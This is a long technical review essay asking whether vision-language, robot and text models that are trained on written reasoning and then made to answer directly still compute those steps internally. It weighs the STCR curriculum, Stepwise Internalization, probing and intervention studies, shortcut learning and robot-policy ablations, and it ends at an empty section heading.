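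The change of answer format might also explain the direction of the flip. In the *SpatialLogic-Bench* example, the response describes image 1 before image 2. After writing millions of such responses, a model tends to name image 1 first, so it may answer "image 1" too often when it has to start with its answer. This doesn't explain why the preference is absent at one seventh, although a model that had barely changed might still be shifting from its old preference for the second image to the new one.

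Position preferences seem shallow. On longer-range pairs in *EgoTSR++*, untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores roughly 85% to 93% forward and 8% to 14% reversed. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B does the opposite, scoring 12% to 24% forward and 83% to 84% reversed. Neither model can do the task, and they differ mainly in which position they favour. A change in which position a model favours therefore needn't reflect a deep change in how it reasons.

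### What the later climb can tell us

Between one seventh and three sevenths, average accuracy rises by 20 points. This may be because the model learnt to represent hems and sleeves while writing about them, then needed a few million labels to connect those representations to a direct answer. If the first labels did little more than change the format of the answer, retained features would produce this low start and quick recovery.

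The overall upward trend in accuracy doesn't show whether the label stage builds on the reasoning, though Yang and colleagues present it as support for their curriculum. Accuracy also tends to rise with more labels when a model learns a task from scratch. Four million additional labels are a lot of training for a choice between two images, and a model with no reasoning stage might improve just as fast. The labels were still useful at the end, as the last increase in label data raised the average by 1.43 points, with no clear sign of a plateau.

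The final forward-reverse gap of 6.53 points is also uncertain. The gap was 2.01 points at 8/7 and 3.12 at 11/7, and it favoured the forward order at 7/7 and 8/7 but the reversed order at the end. The model had clearly lost untuned Qwen's large bias, but the size of the remaining bias depends on when training stopped. Yang and colleagues give one score for each amount of data, so their results don't show how much another run would have differed.

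### The missing control

Testing whether the label stage builds on the reasoning requires a control: fresh copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the same labels, in the same generated-answer format, without the reasoning stage. One copy should be trained at each of the twelve amounts of label data, so that the two series of scores can be compared. If the reasoning stage leaves useful features behind, the model that had it should reach a given accuracy with fewer labels, but the two series should converge if the label stage simply teaches the task again.

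The current version of the STCR study has no such comparison, because its classifier rows change the output format as well as the supervision. The first version included a "Tag-only" model, which Yang and colleagues dropped from the later one. It scored 15.75% forward and 88.21% reversed, an average of 51.98%. The two-stage model is 35 points better, which would be strong support for the curriculum if taken at face value.

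The details are less persuasive. The label-only model prefers the first image, much as the two-stage model did with two sevenths. This counts against the idea that the flip comes from the format of the written reasoning, because the label-only model never learnt to write any. It also suggests that the run may have stopped during an unstable phase. Corrected for position with the same formula, the label-only model's accuracy is only about 54%, so it had learnt almost nothing from balanced labels that people nearly always agree with.

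*EgoTSR++* reports a much better result for what should be the same control. On its short-gap pairs, Yang and colleagues found:

| Training | Forward (%) | Reversed (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels only** | 69.4 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| **Reasoning only** | 82.4 | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| **Reasoning, then labels** | 84.1 | 78.2 | 81.2 |

This is the group's best evidence that the reasoning stage helps. The two-stage model beats the label-only model by 13.4 points, in both orders and in the same kind of test. If the comparison is fair, the label stage did not simply teach the task from scratch. However, the advantage is well under half the size of the one in the first version of the STCR study, so it is hard to say how large the benefit is.

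The comparison may be unfair because the two-stage model went through an entire additional stage of training. Some of its advantage may come from more training on robot images, regardless of the accompanying text. *EgoTSR++* doesn't separately report the training computation for the two-stage model in the table. The label-only model used 0.22 times as much as the group's full model, which also trained on longer tasks.

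The reasoning examples also end in labels. If the numbers in *From Perception to Planning* apply, the two-stage model was trained on 15 million labels in its first stage and 16 million in its second, about twice as many as a label-only model trained on the second set alone. In the STCR study's own series, going from 6/7 to 12/7 doubled the number of labels and raised average accuracy by more than 5 points. The extra labels could therefore account for part of the 13.4-point difference, although doubling them may have a larger or smaller effect without a reasoning stage.

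Another result in *EgoTSR++* suggests that the label-only model was a weak comparison. Yang and colleagues trained a simple baseline on 100,000 single frames, with a target of 0 for the earlier frame in each pair and 1 for the later one. The baseline scored each image separately and chose the one with the higher score. It reached 70.6%, higher than the label-only model, without any written reasoning and with 0.18 times the full model's computation. The baseline also has an anomaly, a forward-reverse gap of 9.4 points, even though swapping two images shouldn't change their separate scores. Ties might explain this if the program always resolved them in favour of the same position. Despite this doubt, a model can evidently learn more from time-derived labels than the label-only model did.

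The advantage of the reasoning stage shrinks on pairs from longer tasks. *From Perception to Planning* (Yang et al.) reports an average of 51.8% for labels alone and 55.8% for reasoning followed by labels, both close to chance.

*EgoTSR++* also tests whether the order of the stages matters. Training on reasoning, then labels, then labels accompanied by a list of subtasks gave 92.4% on the longer tasks, while mixing all three kinds of data gave 69.6%. The paper reports the same data budget for both runs, so this comparison is better controlled than most. But the model trained in sequence was still at 55.8% before the third stage, so the large gain came with the subtask lists. That model also finished on questions in the test's format, whereas the mixed model was trained on all the formats throughout. The result therefore supports ending with data suited to the test, but it is weak evidence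 that reasoning has to come first.

A fairer control would keep every image pair from the reasoning stage, delete the descriptions, and train on the remaining answers before moving on to the usual labels. Both models would then train on the same 31 million answers, with similar computation, because a short description adds little to an input that is mostly two images. If the control also reached about 87% on the STCR test, the descriptions would have added nothing to accuracy there. If it fell well short, the original model would have learned something from the descriptions that the answers alone did not provide, either reasoning steps or better visual features.

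## Do text models still compute the steps they no longer write?

Internalised reasoning is easier to look for in arithmetic than in robot videos, because researchers know every intermediate value in advance and can search for it inside a model. Several of the arithmetic experiments also have a control that the STCR study lacks, a copy of the model trained on answers alone. The experiments show that text models can keep computing intermediate values after they stop writing them. However, these values often differ from the ones the model used to write, and some models with good scores use shortcuts.

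### Removing the steps a few at a time

The idea of teaching a model to write its steps and then gradually taking them away comes from Stepwise Internalization, the method that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024. They illustrate it with 12 × 34. Every number has its digits reversed, so that the units come first. The working consists of 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which become "8 4" and "0 6 3", and the answer 408 becomes "8 0 4". Training then deletes the working from the left:

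| Tokens removed | Training example |
|---|---|
| **0** | 2 1 × 4 3 = 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| **1** | 2 1 × 4 3 = 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| **3** | 2 1 × 4 3 = 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| **6** | 2 1 × 4 3 = = 8 0 4 |

For a problem x with working z₁, …, z_m and answer y, the loss after s deletions is

−log p(y, z_{s+1}, …, z_m | x)

Once s reaches m, this is −log p(y | x), the loss of the STCR label stage. The number of deletions grows linearly with training:

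s(t) = ⌊Δ · t / T⌋

Here t is the number of updates so far, T is the number of updates in an epoch (one pass through the training data), and Δ is the number of tokens removed per epoch. Deng and colleagues set Δ to 8, so training removes one more token every eighth of an epoch. The working for a 9-digit multiplication has a median length of 246 tokens, which takes about 31 epochs to remove.

They tried the method on multiplication and on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

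| Model and task | Writes its steps | Steps gradually removed | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Small, 9-digit multiplication** | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| **GPT-2 Small, GSM8K** | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| **GPT-2 Medium, GSM8K** | 44 | 35 | 17 |
| **Phi-3 3.8B, GSM8K** | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| **Mistral 7B, GSM8K** | 68 | 51 | 38 |

The multiplication result is strong evidence that the reasoning data made the difference, because GPT-2 Small learned nothing useful from answers alone. The benefit on word problems is smaller and varies widely between models. Mistral kept 13 of the 30 points it gained from writing its steps, while Phi-3 kept 3 of 46. Model size doesn't explain this variation, because both GPT-2 models are smaller than Phi-3 and kept more than half of their gain.

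The method also has a limit on multiplication, as GPT-2 Small still had to write out some of the steps for 11-digit numbers. A version that did this stayed above 70% accuracy and ran four times as fast as one that wrote out every step.

### What happens when the steps go too quickly

Training of this kind is fragile. Deng and colleagues tested several changes to the method on 7-digit multiplication, and each did worse than the full version. When they removed 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8, the model never learnt to answer without its working. Even at 8 tokens, accuracy once dropped to zero before recovering.

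Two precautions made that recovery possible. One is removal smoothing, which occasionally deletes a few more tokens than the schedule requires. The number of extra deletions, o, has probability proportional to e^(−4o), so it is zero 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the model gets some practice at the next stage. Without smoothing, accuracy collapsed after about 50 deletions and didn't recover. The other is resetting the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, after each deletion. The optimiser maintains running estimates of gradient size, which are wrong as soon as the loss changes. Without the resets, accuracy collapsed after about 100 deletions.

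Deleting the reasoning tokens from the right worked much worse than deleting them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones. A model that has just written most of its working has few positions left to compute the rest, whereas it can spread the early steps over the whole input. Results can also depend on the random seed. In two runs on 9-digit multiplication that differed only in their seed, one model solved the task and the other failed.

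In the STCR recipe, Yang and colleagues drop the whole description at once between stages and expect the model to "rely on the reasoning pathways learned during pre-training". Stepwise Internalization would take ten epochs to remove an 80-token description. The comparison isn't exact, since the STCR learning rate is 250 times smaller and the remarks about a robot's gripper depend much less on one another than the steps of a multiplication do. Still, the arithmetic runs suggest that a sudden change of loss can erase what a model learned from the written steps.

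Such a failure would also be harder to notice in the STCR study. When GPT-2 loses its ability to multiply, its accuracy stays at zero, but a VLM can relearn to compare photographs from the labels alone, so its accuracy could recover.

### Why gradual removal can work

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) analysed a puzzle simple enough for a mathematical proof. A model receives a row of random bits and must predict whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. Suppose the positions are 2, 5 and 7. Labels alone reveal very little about them, because a model that has found 2 and 5 but not 7 still matches the labels only half the time, no better than guessing.

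The written steps provide it. They give the running result after each hidden position, with ⊕ meaning "odd number of ones":

z₁ = x₂,  z₂ = x₂ ⊕ x₅,  z₃ = x₂ ⊕ x₅ ⊕ x₇

The first step exposes position 2 on its own. When training deletes that step, the model has to produce z₂ directly, but it already picks out x₂ and needs to find only one more position. The next deletion adds position 7 in the same way. At the end, the network computes

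y = σ(x₂ + x₅ + x₇)

where σ is 1 for an odd total and 0 for an even one. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this procedure succeeds with high probability in a simplified one-layer network, and gives the right answer on every possible input. Had all the steps disappeared together after the first stage, the model would have known position 2 and faced much the same blind search for the rest.

The final network adds up three bits at once and checks whether the total is odd, so it no longer computes the running results. Tsilivis and colleagues define internalisation as giving the same answers as the step-by-step procedure in less time, which the network does perfectly. Under the stricter definition, which requires hidden intermediate steps that the answer depends on, it has internalised none of the reasoning. A model can therefore need written steps to learn a task without computing those steps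 once it has learned it.

Their experiments with ordinary transformers suggest something similar. The task was to keep a running total modulo n (the remainder after division by n) over up to 25 numbers. Training on final totals alone failed, training on every intermediate total succeeded, and gradually removing the intermediate totals often produced a model that gave the final one immediately. These models had four layers, and some other successful models had only one, which is far too few to do 25 additions in sequence. For a fixed number of parameters, making the network wider helped more than making it deeper, which also suggests that the model does much of the computation in parallel.

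Removing steps from the right failed in every run here, on three versions of the task where removing them from the left succeeded about a third of the time. Tsilivis and colleagues, unlike Deng and colleagues, attribute this to where the model does its condensed calculation. That position is always just after the input when steps are removed from the left, but it moves at every stage when they are removed from the right.

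The stages did not need a fixed order. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained models on a random mixture of examples with long, short and no working, plus a token specifying the response length. With the same total number of examples, a single model learnt both to answer directly and to write out every step. This suggests that the intermediate lengths matter more than the schedule. A developer could try the same with the robot data by cutting the descriptions to many different lengths and mixing them, which would take almost no extra effort.

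### Inside a model that learnt to multiply

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed look inside such a model. It studies a very small transformer, with two layers and four attention heads per layer, trained with Stepwise Internalization to multiply 4-digit numbers. An attention head is a part of a layer that fetches information from selected earlier positions. The model reached 100% accuracy after 13 epochs. A copy trained only on answers was still at about 1% after 60 epochs, so extra training can't explain the difference. Giving the answer-only model 12 layers didn't help either.

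The unsuccessful model got about 81% of individual digits right. It learnt the digits at both ends of the answer and never learnt most of the middle ones, which depend on many more pairs of input digits. To see why, write a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, … for the digits of the two numbers, starting from the units. The total for column k of the answer is

ĉ_k = Σ a_i b_j + r_{k−1}

where the sum runs over all pairs with i + j = k, and r_{k−1} is the carry from the column before. The digit to write is the remainder when ĉ_k is divided by 10, and the new carry is ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

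In the successful model, each first-layer head attends to one digit from each number and stores a blend of the two at the current position. For instance, the hundreds digit in a 4-digit multiplication problem depends on the products a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry. The model stores the digits for the first product at the position of b₀ and the digits for the other two at the position of b₂. To predict the hundreds digit, the second-layer heads retrieve these pairs from those positions, along with other stored pairs that provide the information for the carry.

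Bai and colleagues supported this account with two tests. When they changed one input digit at a time, the successful model's predictions responded to every digit that should matter, while the unsuccessful model's predictions for the middle digits did not respond to some of them. A linear probe also recovered the column totals ĉ_k from the successful model's hidden states, with much larger errors for the unsuccessful model. Neither test directly shows that the answer depends on the stored totals, because neither changes a total inside the model to see whether the answer changes.

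They then used the column totals to teach a model that had never seen any working. They trained two of its second-layer heads to predict ĉ_k at each digit of the answer, adding the squared error of those predictions to the usual loss. The model reached 99% accuracy and developed similar attention patterns. So a network that learns to represent these totals can multiply, which makes it more plausible that the internalised model uses them too. The extra loss still supervises intermediate values, but the model never has to write them out.

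The model computes something slightly different from what it used to write. The written working multiplied the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time and added up the rows, whereas the totals that Bai and colleagues recovered go column by column. Deng and colleagues' working for a 4-digit problem takes 46 tokens, and a two-layer network has too few layers to carry out a procedure of that length in sequence. The model seems to have found a method with fewer sequential steps that suits its architecture, and the written working helped it learn that method.

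### The same structure without any reasoning data

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure of ordinary training to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many digits far from it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the difficulty comes from how the calculation is laid out for the network, because each step of long multiplication as children learn it involves only two digits and a carry.

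In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found that a small change of layout made a large difference when they trained six-layer transformers on 4-digit multiplication with answers only. With a space between the digits, their best model reached 89% accuracy, and two others with different random seeds reached 80% and 78%. The only run without spaces reached 1%. They suggest that the space gives the model a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one.

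Satariyan and colleagues also changed an intermediate value directly, a test that has not been run on the internalised model. Two problems can have the same sum of products in one column, say 21, but different carries into it. A carry of 10 makes the total 31 and the digit 1, while a carry of 5 makes the total 26 and the digit 6. The researchers copied the hidden state just before that digit from the problem with the smaller carry into the one with the larger. If the model uses the carry, its answer should change from 1 to 6. In one middle column, the digit changed as predicted in 46% of cases when they copied the state after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth.

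In some other columns, the same change had only a partial effect because the model still stored the carry at a neighbouring position. Since the two problems always had the same sum of products, the experiment can't show whether the hidden state contained the carry or the column's total. Either would be an intermediate value that the answer depends on.

This model's training data contained no written steps. If researchers found equally convincing evidence of an intermediate value in the STCR model, such as the distance from hem to collar, they couldn't conclude that the reasoning stage had produced it. They would need to run the same test on a model trained only on labels.

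### Why a readable value may not be a used one

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, probed the Mistral 7B model that Deng and colleagues had trained. The problems were chains of small sums such as

E = 8;  D = E − 5;  C = D + 2;  B = C + 5;  A = B − 1

with a request for A. For each of the model's 32 layers, Yu trained a probe to read the value of each letter from the hidden state at the end of the question. The values became readable one after another, each deeper in the network than the last. In three-step problems the second value began to appear clearly at around layer 20, and in four-step problems at around layer 23. With five steps, the model ran out of layers before it reached the end. Its accuracy fell accordingly, from 78% on three steps to 32% on four and 5% on five.

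This is close to the popular picture of internalised reasoning, in which one written step becomes a few layers of unwritten computation. But the comparison model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 99.8%, 83% and 65% on the same three lengths even though the values in the middle of the chain were barely readable. It had no special training of this kind, and Yu prompted it to answer directly. Yu suspects that it was guessing well from experience.

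Yu's probes may have missed the value of C because they were applied only at the final position. A model that reads from left to right can work out C while reading the line for C and store the value there. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model skipped a step. Qwen is also ten times the size of Mistral, so we can learn little about the training method by comparing their accuracies.

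A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because the model may never use the value. The hidden state might also contain only the inputs needed to compute it, which the probe then learns to combine. Researchers usually keep their probes linear to limit how much the probe can compute, but that doesn't show whether the model uses the value.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found that a small text model kept readable copies of an intermediate result that made no difference to its answer. The model had been trained to produce six latent tokens in place of its written steps. On two-step problems, a probe could read the intermediate result at all six positions, with a confidence close to 100%. They then changed an input so that the result came out wrong, and pasted the correct hidden state back in at one position at a time. Accuracy recovered completely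 at the marker just before the latent tokens, by about 80% at the first token and by up to about 70% at the second. It didn't recover at all from the third token onwards, even though the value was still readable there.

The same model stopped holding every intermediate result once the problems got longer. Liang and Pan found all of them in problems with two or three steps, but from four steps onwards they could reliably read only the last one or two. The arithmetic may partly explain this. Each step multiplied the previous result by a new number, added 1 and kept the remainder after division by 50. Multiplying by 10, for example, discards everything about the previous result except its remainder after division by 5, so the model can answer correctly without keeping much of the history. When Liang and Pan used prime numbers instead of 50, almost no information was lost at each step. The signs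 of step-by-step computation then largely vanished, and accuracy dropped.

Probes can mislead even when researchers find the pattern they expected. Researchers had decoded correct intermediate results from latent tokens and taken this as evidence that the tokens work as a hidden scratchpad. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) revisited this claim in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. They trained a control model with fixed, learnt tokens in place of the latent ones, so it no longer fed its hidden state at one token back in as the next token. On arithmetic word problems, the control's tokens matched the true intermediate results more often overall than those of one of the latent models, but the control answered only 26% of the problems correctly, against 42% for that model.

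Removing the latent tokens altogether showed more clearly whether they mattered. Another latent model, Coconut, fell from 36% to 8% on arithmetic without them. The same method scored 98.0% with the tokens and 97.8% without them on a task that involved following links in a graph. Whether a model uses its hidden steps evidently depends on the task as well as the training.

Similar hidden states don't prove internalisation either. As evidence for it, *CausalFlip (2026)* reports that a model trained with progressively masked steps had hidden states much like those of a model that wrote its steps. On one set of questions about causes, their cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.89, compared with 0.12 between the masked-step model and one trained without steps. But the two similar models had both learnt from written reasoning, so their hidden states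 could be alike because they had acquired the same features, even if the masked-step model didn't compute the steps internally.

Interventions avoid most of these problems. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought (2026)* describes the basic intervention on latent tokens, which replaces the vector at one step and lets the model recompute every later step from it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have another way to compute it, so even this test can miss a step that the model normally uses.

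### Good answers from shortcuts

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch to answer chains of additions and subtractions without writing out the steps. When every training problem listed its equations in the order of calculation, the model was nearly perfect and did work step by step. The evidence for this is stronger than a probe would give. Lin and colleagues replaced hidden states with those from a problem that had different numbers but the same result for the second equation. This affected the answer much more at positions in the first two equations than at later ones, as expected if the later steps use only that result. The intermediate results were at the end of each equation, a position Yu did not probe in Qwen.

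A new model trained on equations in shuffled order scored only about 40% on five-step problems, even when the test equations were in order. It did well when every variable was added or came before a minus sign, but failed when a variable came after a minus sign.

Suppose a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. A model can get c by adding the numbers with their signs, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, in any order, without working out a or b. If the second equation is b = 3 − a instead, the signs of 6 and 2 have to flip, and the model can't flip them reliably without tracking what a stands for. On five-step problems with the equations in order, the shuffled model got 92% right when no variable came after a minus sign, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

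The model's overall score is about what this shortcut alone would produce. If a quarter of the equations after the first have a variable after a minus sign, about 32% (0.75⁴) of five-step problems contain no such equation and can be solved with the shortcut. The model scored between 37% and 43%, depending on the order of the equations, so it seems to have learnt little beyond the shortcut. Judged only by its average of 40%, it would have seemed to reason correctly but make occasional mistakes.

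Much larger models had the same weakness when they had to answer immediately. The accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without any such subtraction, so the number of steps was not its main difficulty. The survey *Opening the Black Box* reports work in which models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple detectors rather than a single procedure.

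Stepwise Internalization doesn't prevent this kind of brittleness. When Yu reversed the order of the equations, the accuracy of Deng and colleagues' Mistral model on three-step problems fell from 78% to 14%, and the intermediate values were no longer readable. Dividing every number by 10 lowered accuracy to 10%. Models that wrote their steps solved nearly all of these problems in any format. The model did carry out the internal steps that Yu had found, but only on problems that looked like its training data.

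Tsilivis and colleagues tested their running-total models on sequences of mostly large numbers, whereas training had used all numbers equally often. In two runs that they followed closely, accuracy on these sequences kept falling as training removed more of the written steps. Across tasks, models that still wrote every step lost little or no accuracy. Unlike models trained with the gradual curriculum, the model trained on a mixture of lengths could still write out its working when asked, and doing so recovered some of the lost accuracy.

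## Does reasoning data still help a visual model that answers without writing its steps?

Robotics researchers have made the comparison that the STCR study lacks. They train copies of one visual model on the same demonstrations, with and without written reasoning, and then have them act without writing anything. The copies trained with reasoning usually do better. However, on visual puzzles with long chains of steps, one model learnt to stop copying out the image as text before solving the puzzle, but failed almost completely when it had to work without writing any steps.

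### Why might reasoning help a robot?

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this reasoning format in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started from OpenVLA, a VLM that outputs movements for a robot arm. Before each movement, their version writes out the task, a plan, the current subtask and a rough movement in words, such as "move left". It then gives the pixel positions of the gripper and the objects in view. On tasks with new objects, instructions and spatial relations, this raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points. It also increased the output for each movement from 7 tokens to 350.

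Chen and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit without the delay, so they tested three explanations of where it comes from.

Training on written reasoning might improve the model's representations. For example, a model that learns to write where a carrot is must represent the carrot's position in its hidden states, and can then use that position to choose a movement. If so, the training should help even if the model never writes its reasoning while acting. Three training recipes test this. In reasoning pre-training, the model first learns only to write reasoning, then only to predict actions. In co-training, it learns both at once, but from separate examples. In reasoning dropout, each example has reasoning followed by an action, but a random number of the reasoning steps are deleted, sometimes all of them, so the model also practises acting without reasoning first.

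Reasoning might also make the task easier to learn. It is simpler to get from "move left" to the right motor command than to get there from an image, so a model could start with the easy mapping and work up to the full one. To test this, Chen and colleagues used scaffolding, which is the same as dropout except that the model only reads the reasoning and never learns to write it. With r for the reasoning steps that survive deletion and a for the action, dropout minimises

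−log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

and scaffolding minimises only the second term.

Finally, the benefit might come from the extra computation that a long output allows. To test this, Chen and colleagues put 50 to 350 meaningless "thinking tokens" (full stops) before the action.

They compared the recipes on LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. Each policy (a model that chooses a robot's actions) made 50 attempts at every task in each of three settings: the standard one, one with objects in less familiar starting positions, and one that also added distracting objects. The table gives success rates in per cent:

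| Training | Writes reasoning while acting? | Standard setting | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions only** | No | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| **Full written reasoning** | Yes | 90.8 | 76.6 |
| **Reasoning dropout** | No | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| **Reasoning pre-training** | No | 87.1 | 72.8 |
| **Scaffolding** | No | 84.1 | 70.3 |
| **Co-training** | No | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| **Thinking tokens** | Filler only | 78.9–79.8 | 63.4–63.9 |

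Dropout performs as well as full reasoning without writing any steps. On average, pre-training gains 5.4 points over the plain policy, scaffolding gains 2.9 and co-training gains 1.9, while thinking tokens lose 3.8. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, but they reflect chance variation between attempts, not between training runs, so the smaller gains are less certain than these errors suggest.

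Adding thinking tokens hurt performance, which suggests that these policies weren't short of computation. This is an imperfect test of whether extra computation helps, because a string of identical full stops can't carry a result forward as a written step can. But on LIBERO the model keeps most of the benefit of reasoning when it writes nothing, so computation while acting can't be the main source of that benefit.

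The model needs to learn to write the reasoning. Dropout beats scaffolding by about 6 points, and the two differ only in that dropout applies a loss to the reasoning tokens. But learning to write the reasoning isn't enough, since the co-trained model learns that too and gains little. Chen and colleagues suspect that the problem is learning reasoning and actions at the same time, because by the time the reasoning has produced good representations, the model has already learnt a poor mapping from images to actions that doesn't use them.

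Robot developers have since combined these training methods. *EgoLAP* (2026) describes a model that is trained to act directly on half of its labelled examples. On another quarter, it is given the reasoning as input but isn't trained to write it, and on the rest it is trained to write the reasoning as well as act.

### The recipe closest to reasoning first, labels afterwards

Reasoning pre-training is the closest match to the STCR curriculum because it removes the reasoning all at once between two stages. It adds 5.4 points on LIBERO, compared with 9.2 for full reasoning.

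Chen and colleagues' experiment is a cleaner test in one respect. Its first stage contains no actions, so extra action labels can't explain the gain, whereas the STCR reasoning examples end in answers, which gives the two-stage model more labels than its control. However, Chen and colleagues' reasoning includes phrases such as "move left", which are close to labels because they describe the robot's next movement, so the first stage teaches a coarse version of the second.

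The pre-trained policy also received more training: 100,000 updates on reasoning, then the same 200,000 updates on actions as the plain policy. Chen and colleagues report that some policies did about as well after 100,000 updates as after 200,000, so training the plain policy on actions for longer probably would not have matched it. But the extra updates may have helped partly by making the model more familiar with the images, regardless of the text.

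The outputs also differ. A robot policy produces a movement and can often correct a small error at its next decision, while a task-progress judgement is a single choice with no second attempt. To pick up a carrot, a robot mostly needs to know exactly where the gripper and the carrot are, but a judge of progress also has to relate those positions to the goal. The gain on LIBERO therefore makes a similar gain in the STCR study more plausible, but it is weak evidence of how large that gain would be.

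### Where writing still helps

Chen and colleagues repeated the most promising recipes with a real robot arm and the more varied Bridge dataset. Each policy made 111 attempts:

| Training | Writes reasoning while acting? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Full written reasoning** | Yes | 77.5 |
| **Reasoning pre-training** | No | 69.4 |
| **Reasoning dropout** | No | 60.4 |
| **Actions only** | No | 50.5 |

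Pre-training scored 8 points below full reasoning, which could be chance given standard errors of 4 to 5 points. Dropout's 17-point shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance, and it is unusually informative because both scores come from the same parameters. For this comparison, Chen and colleagues used the model that Zawalski and colleagues had released, which can also act without writing its reasoning because many of its training examples happened to lack reasoning. Without written reasoning, the model lost about 17 of the 27 points it had gained over the plain policy. A policy trained with deliberate dropout might have lost less.

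The losses were concentrated in certain tasks, although each of these figures comes from only about ten attempts. When the robot had to place an object high up, success fell from 58% to 25% without written reasoning, partly because the arm hit the platform. When it had to reach for ketchup, a wrench or a mallet, success fell from 67% to 22%, and the pre-training policy failed every time. But the pre-training and dropout policies succeeded in every attempt to move a mushroom or carrot to the left or right of the other, compared with 75% for full written reasoning and 62.5% for the policy trained on actions only. Bridge contains many instructions about left and right, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the policies had internalised those concepts.

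They offer a similar explanation for LIBERO, where plans and subtasks hardly vary for a given task and a model can memorise them. This weakens the case for internalised reasoning, because if the plan for putting a bowl in a drawer is always the same, a policy can follow it without any reasoning, written or internal. On Bridge, the steps had to fit less familiar situations. A policy that had internalised them should have lost little by not writing them out, but it lost most of its advantage.

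### Hiding the reasoning from the action

Lu, You and colleagues (2026) argue in *TacitVLA* that Chen and colleagues' comparison also varied the mixture of training data. Their stricter comparison uses three versions of a policy in which a VLM writes the reasoning and a separate action module computes the movement from the VLM's hidden states. The first version trains without reasoning. In the second, the action module can read the written reasoning. The third trains on the same sequences with the same losses as the second, but a mask hides the reasoning from the action module, so the policy can act without writing any.

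The next table gives results on LIBERO-Plus, which changes features of the LIBERO tasks such as the robot's starting position, and on 441 simulated driving scenes:

| | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO-Plus, success (%)** | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| **Driving, scene score (%)** | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| **LIBERO-Plus, delay per decision (ms)** | 147 | 495 | 147 |
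| **Driving, delay per decision (ms)** | 127 | 269 | 127 |

The policy with hidden reasoning keeps nearly all of the benefit without writing out its steps. Lu and colleagues attribute this to better representations in the VLM. When a model generates reasoning from images and instructions it already has, the written steps can add computation but not information, and here the extra computation made almost no difference.

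One driving measure is a partial exception. The policy that writes its steps travelled 1.01 km for each collision it caused or departure from the road, compared with 0.87 km for each of the other two. The difference is larger than the variation between runs, so writing the steps may prevent a few rare errors that an average score hides.

These results seem to contradict the weak performance of co-training, in which the action couldn't draw on the reasoning either. The difference may arise because Lu and colleagues' VLM also learns to predict a copy of the movement, as tokens, immediately after the reasoning. Unlike co-training, this connects reasoning to action inside the VLM, even though the action module never receives the text.

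Some text is hard to do without because it stores things that the current image doesn't show. Such a record helps when a robot has to press a button a set number of times, though a model given two photographs of a half-folded shirt doesn't need one. In the button task, Lu and colleagues' policy without reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, while the two with reasoning reached 73.3% and 74.3% by keeping a written list of completed subtasks. The hidden-reasoning policy still writes this list, but it writes while the arm is moving and reads the list at the next decision.

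The robot studies therefore support retained features more than internalised steps. Learning to describe the scene gives the network information that its actions can use, and on familiar tasks little else seems to matter. Silent steps remain possible on LIBERO and in driving, because neither study alters the network's internal representation of a subtask or object position to test whether the movement changes accordingly. On Bridge, performance drops enough without the written steps that silent ones are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

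### Direct answers straight after reasoning training

The STCR study doesn't report how well its model could answer directly at the end of the reasoning stage. Experiments on other models suggest that this ability varies.

In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026), text models that learnt to choose actions after written reasoning also became better at choosing them without it, and accuracy with and without reasoning rose in parallel during training. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) reports a similar result for a robot policy that learnt to reason in latent tokens. With those tokens removed at test time, the policy succeeded in 61.4% of attempts, compared with 55.2% for a copy that had never learnt to reason.

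*VisReason* (2025) provides contrary evidence from a VLM that learnt to zoom in on parts of an image before answering questions. When it had to answer immediately, it behaved much like the original model on questions about text and documents. The written process gave larger gains on questions that depended on fine detail in one part of the image.

The STCR model looks more like this last case, since its accuracy after the smallest amount of label training was still close to untuned Qwen's. Comparing two photographs of a gripper also depends on fine detail in one part of the image.

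### Solving a puzzle without transcribing it

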